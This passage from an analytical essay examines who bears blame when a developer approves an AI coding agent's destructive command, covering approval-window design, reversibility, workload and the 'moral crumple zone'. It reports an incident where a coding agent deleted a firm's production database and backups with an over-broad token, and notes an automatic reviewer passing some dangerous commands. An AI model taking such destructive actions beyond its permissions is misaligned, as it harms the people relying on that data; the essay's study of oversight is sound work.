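| Poor display | Comparable people do much better with a clearer one | Show the full path and what the folder contains | Well supported |
| Too little time | The harm begins before a person could read and respond | A delay, or a way to undo the action | Only after she approved |
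| Excessive workload | Comparable people do better with fewer agents or requests | Fewer of either | Plausible but untested |
| Inadequate knowledge | People see the path but don't know what it means | Training, or a label such as "live customer data" | Possible for the three who approved the full path |
| Neglect | She did less than a reasonable standard required, and the missing check would probably have helped | A warning, closer supervision or discipline | Some evidence |

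Showing the whole path is the clearest remedy, but it would not help with every command. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever code is in that file. They found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 cases, and that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of those. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and suggest that approval requests should make it clearer whether an action is reversible. A warning such as "This cannot be undone" would help someone who didn't recognise the path.

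Making the action reversible would be better still. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. With this system, the invented developer's deadline would have moved from 14:37:23 to the end of the session. Her colleague might have replied to the message at 14:39 that agent B was in the wrong folder.

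PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent used an access token with much broader permissions than its intended purpose required, and the deletion required no confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database. A better approval window or more attentive staff would not have prevented the deletion, because nobody was asked to approve it. PocketOS needed a narrower token, a confirmation step and backups stored elsewhere.

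If workload is the problem, the company can reduce the number of requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several Claude Code plans. In this mode, a model decides which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* defends the change partly by noting that users approve 97% of requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. In the invented case, 41 of the 42 requests should have been approved. The test that Hyrax describes is stronger evidence for the change, because the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the reviewer still let 116 dangerous commands through.

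Asking developers to write rules in advance may not help much. In Yan's experiment, another group set its own rules for actions such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about. This group blocked fewer unwanted actions than the people who had to decide about every one. The company would protect live data better by prohibiting agents from deleting it at all.

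The evidence of neglect is that the developer approved nine earlier commands without opening the full text. If the company's rules told her to read every command in full, she broke them repeatedly. Pressing the arrow at 14:37 would have revealed the danger. But 10 of the 12 people who saw the same window also approved the deletion. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of 16 people said they read permission prompts carefully. These samples are small or self-selected, but they suggest her habit was common. If most of the staff share it, disciplining one of them is unlikely to fix it.

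### Who is responsible?

It is true that the developer approved the deletion, and a company could easily end its review there. The developer may then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" (Elish, 2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and the system's reputation survives.

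One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident and made it worse, but she objects that people considered those actions in isolation from the designers, the managers who had ignored a recurring fault, and the regulators.

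The idea fits the invented developer only in part. She had complete control over whether the command ran, but she lacked information, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight should support both the "epistemic and causal conditions" of moral responsibility, which means that the overseer must be able to know what is happening and to change it. The approval window met the causal condition but did badly on the epistemic one.

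One objection is that she still owed a duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Checking the agents was her job. She could tell that the end of the path was missing, and opening it would have taken about a second. Aviation law is strict about such roles. Elish quotes the American rule that the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Elish thinks responsibility has failed to keep up with how control is now shared, but she says she is writing about perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so her argument does not show that an overseer owes no duty of care.

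The objection seems right that the developer should have opened a deletion command she could see was incomplete, and the company can reasonably tell her so. But it has much less reason to dismiss her, given how her peers did in the replay.

Her employer also owed a duty of care. It gave her three agents to watch, left live data within their reach and kept no recent backup. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent. It also favours strict liability, under which a firm has to pay for the harm whether or not anyone was careless, so the shop's customers would not have to prove whose mistake it was. But the developer may have configured agent B herself. If she gave it access to the live folder to save time, she did so without a request interrupting her other work and probably with the full path in front of her. The team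 should therefore find out who granted the access, and what that person knew, before deciding how much blame to assign to her three-second approval at 14:37.
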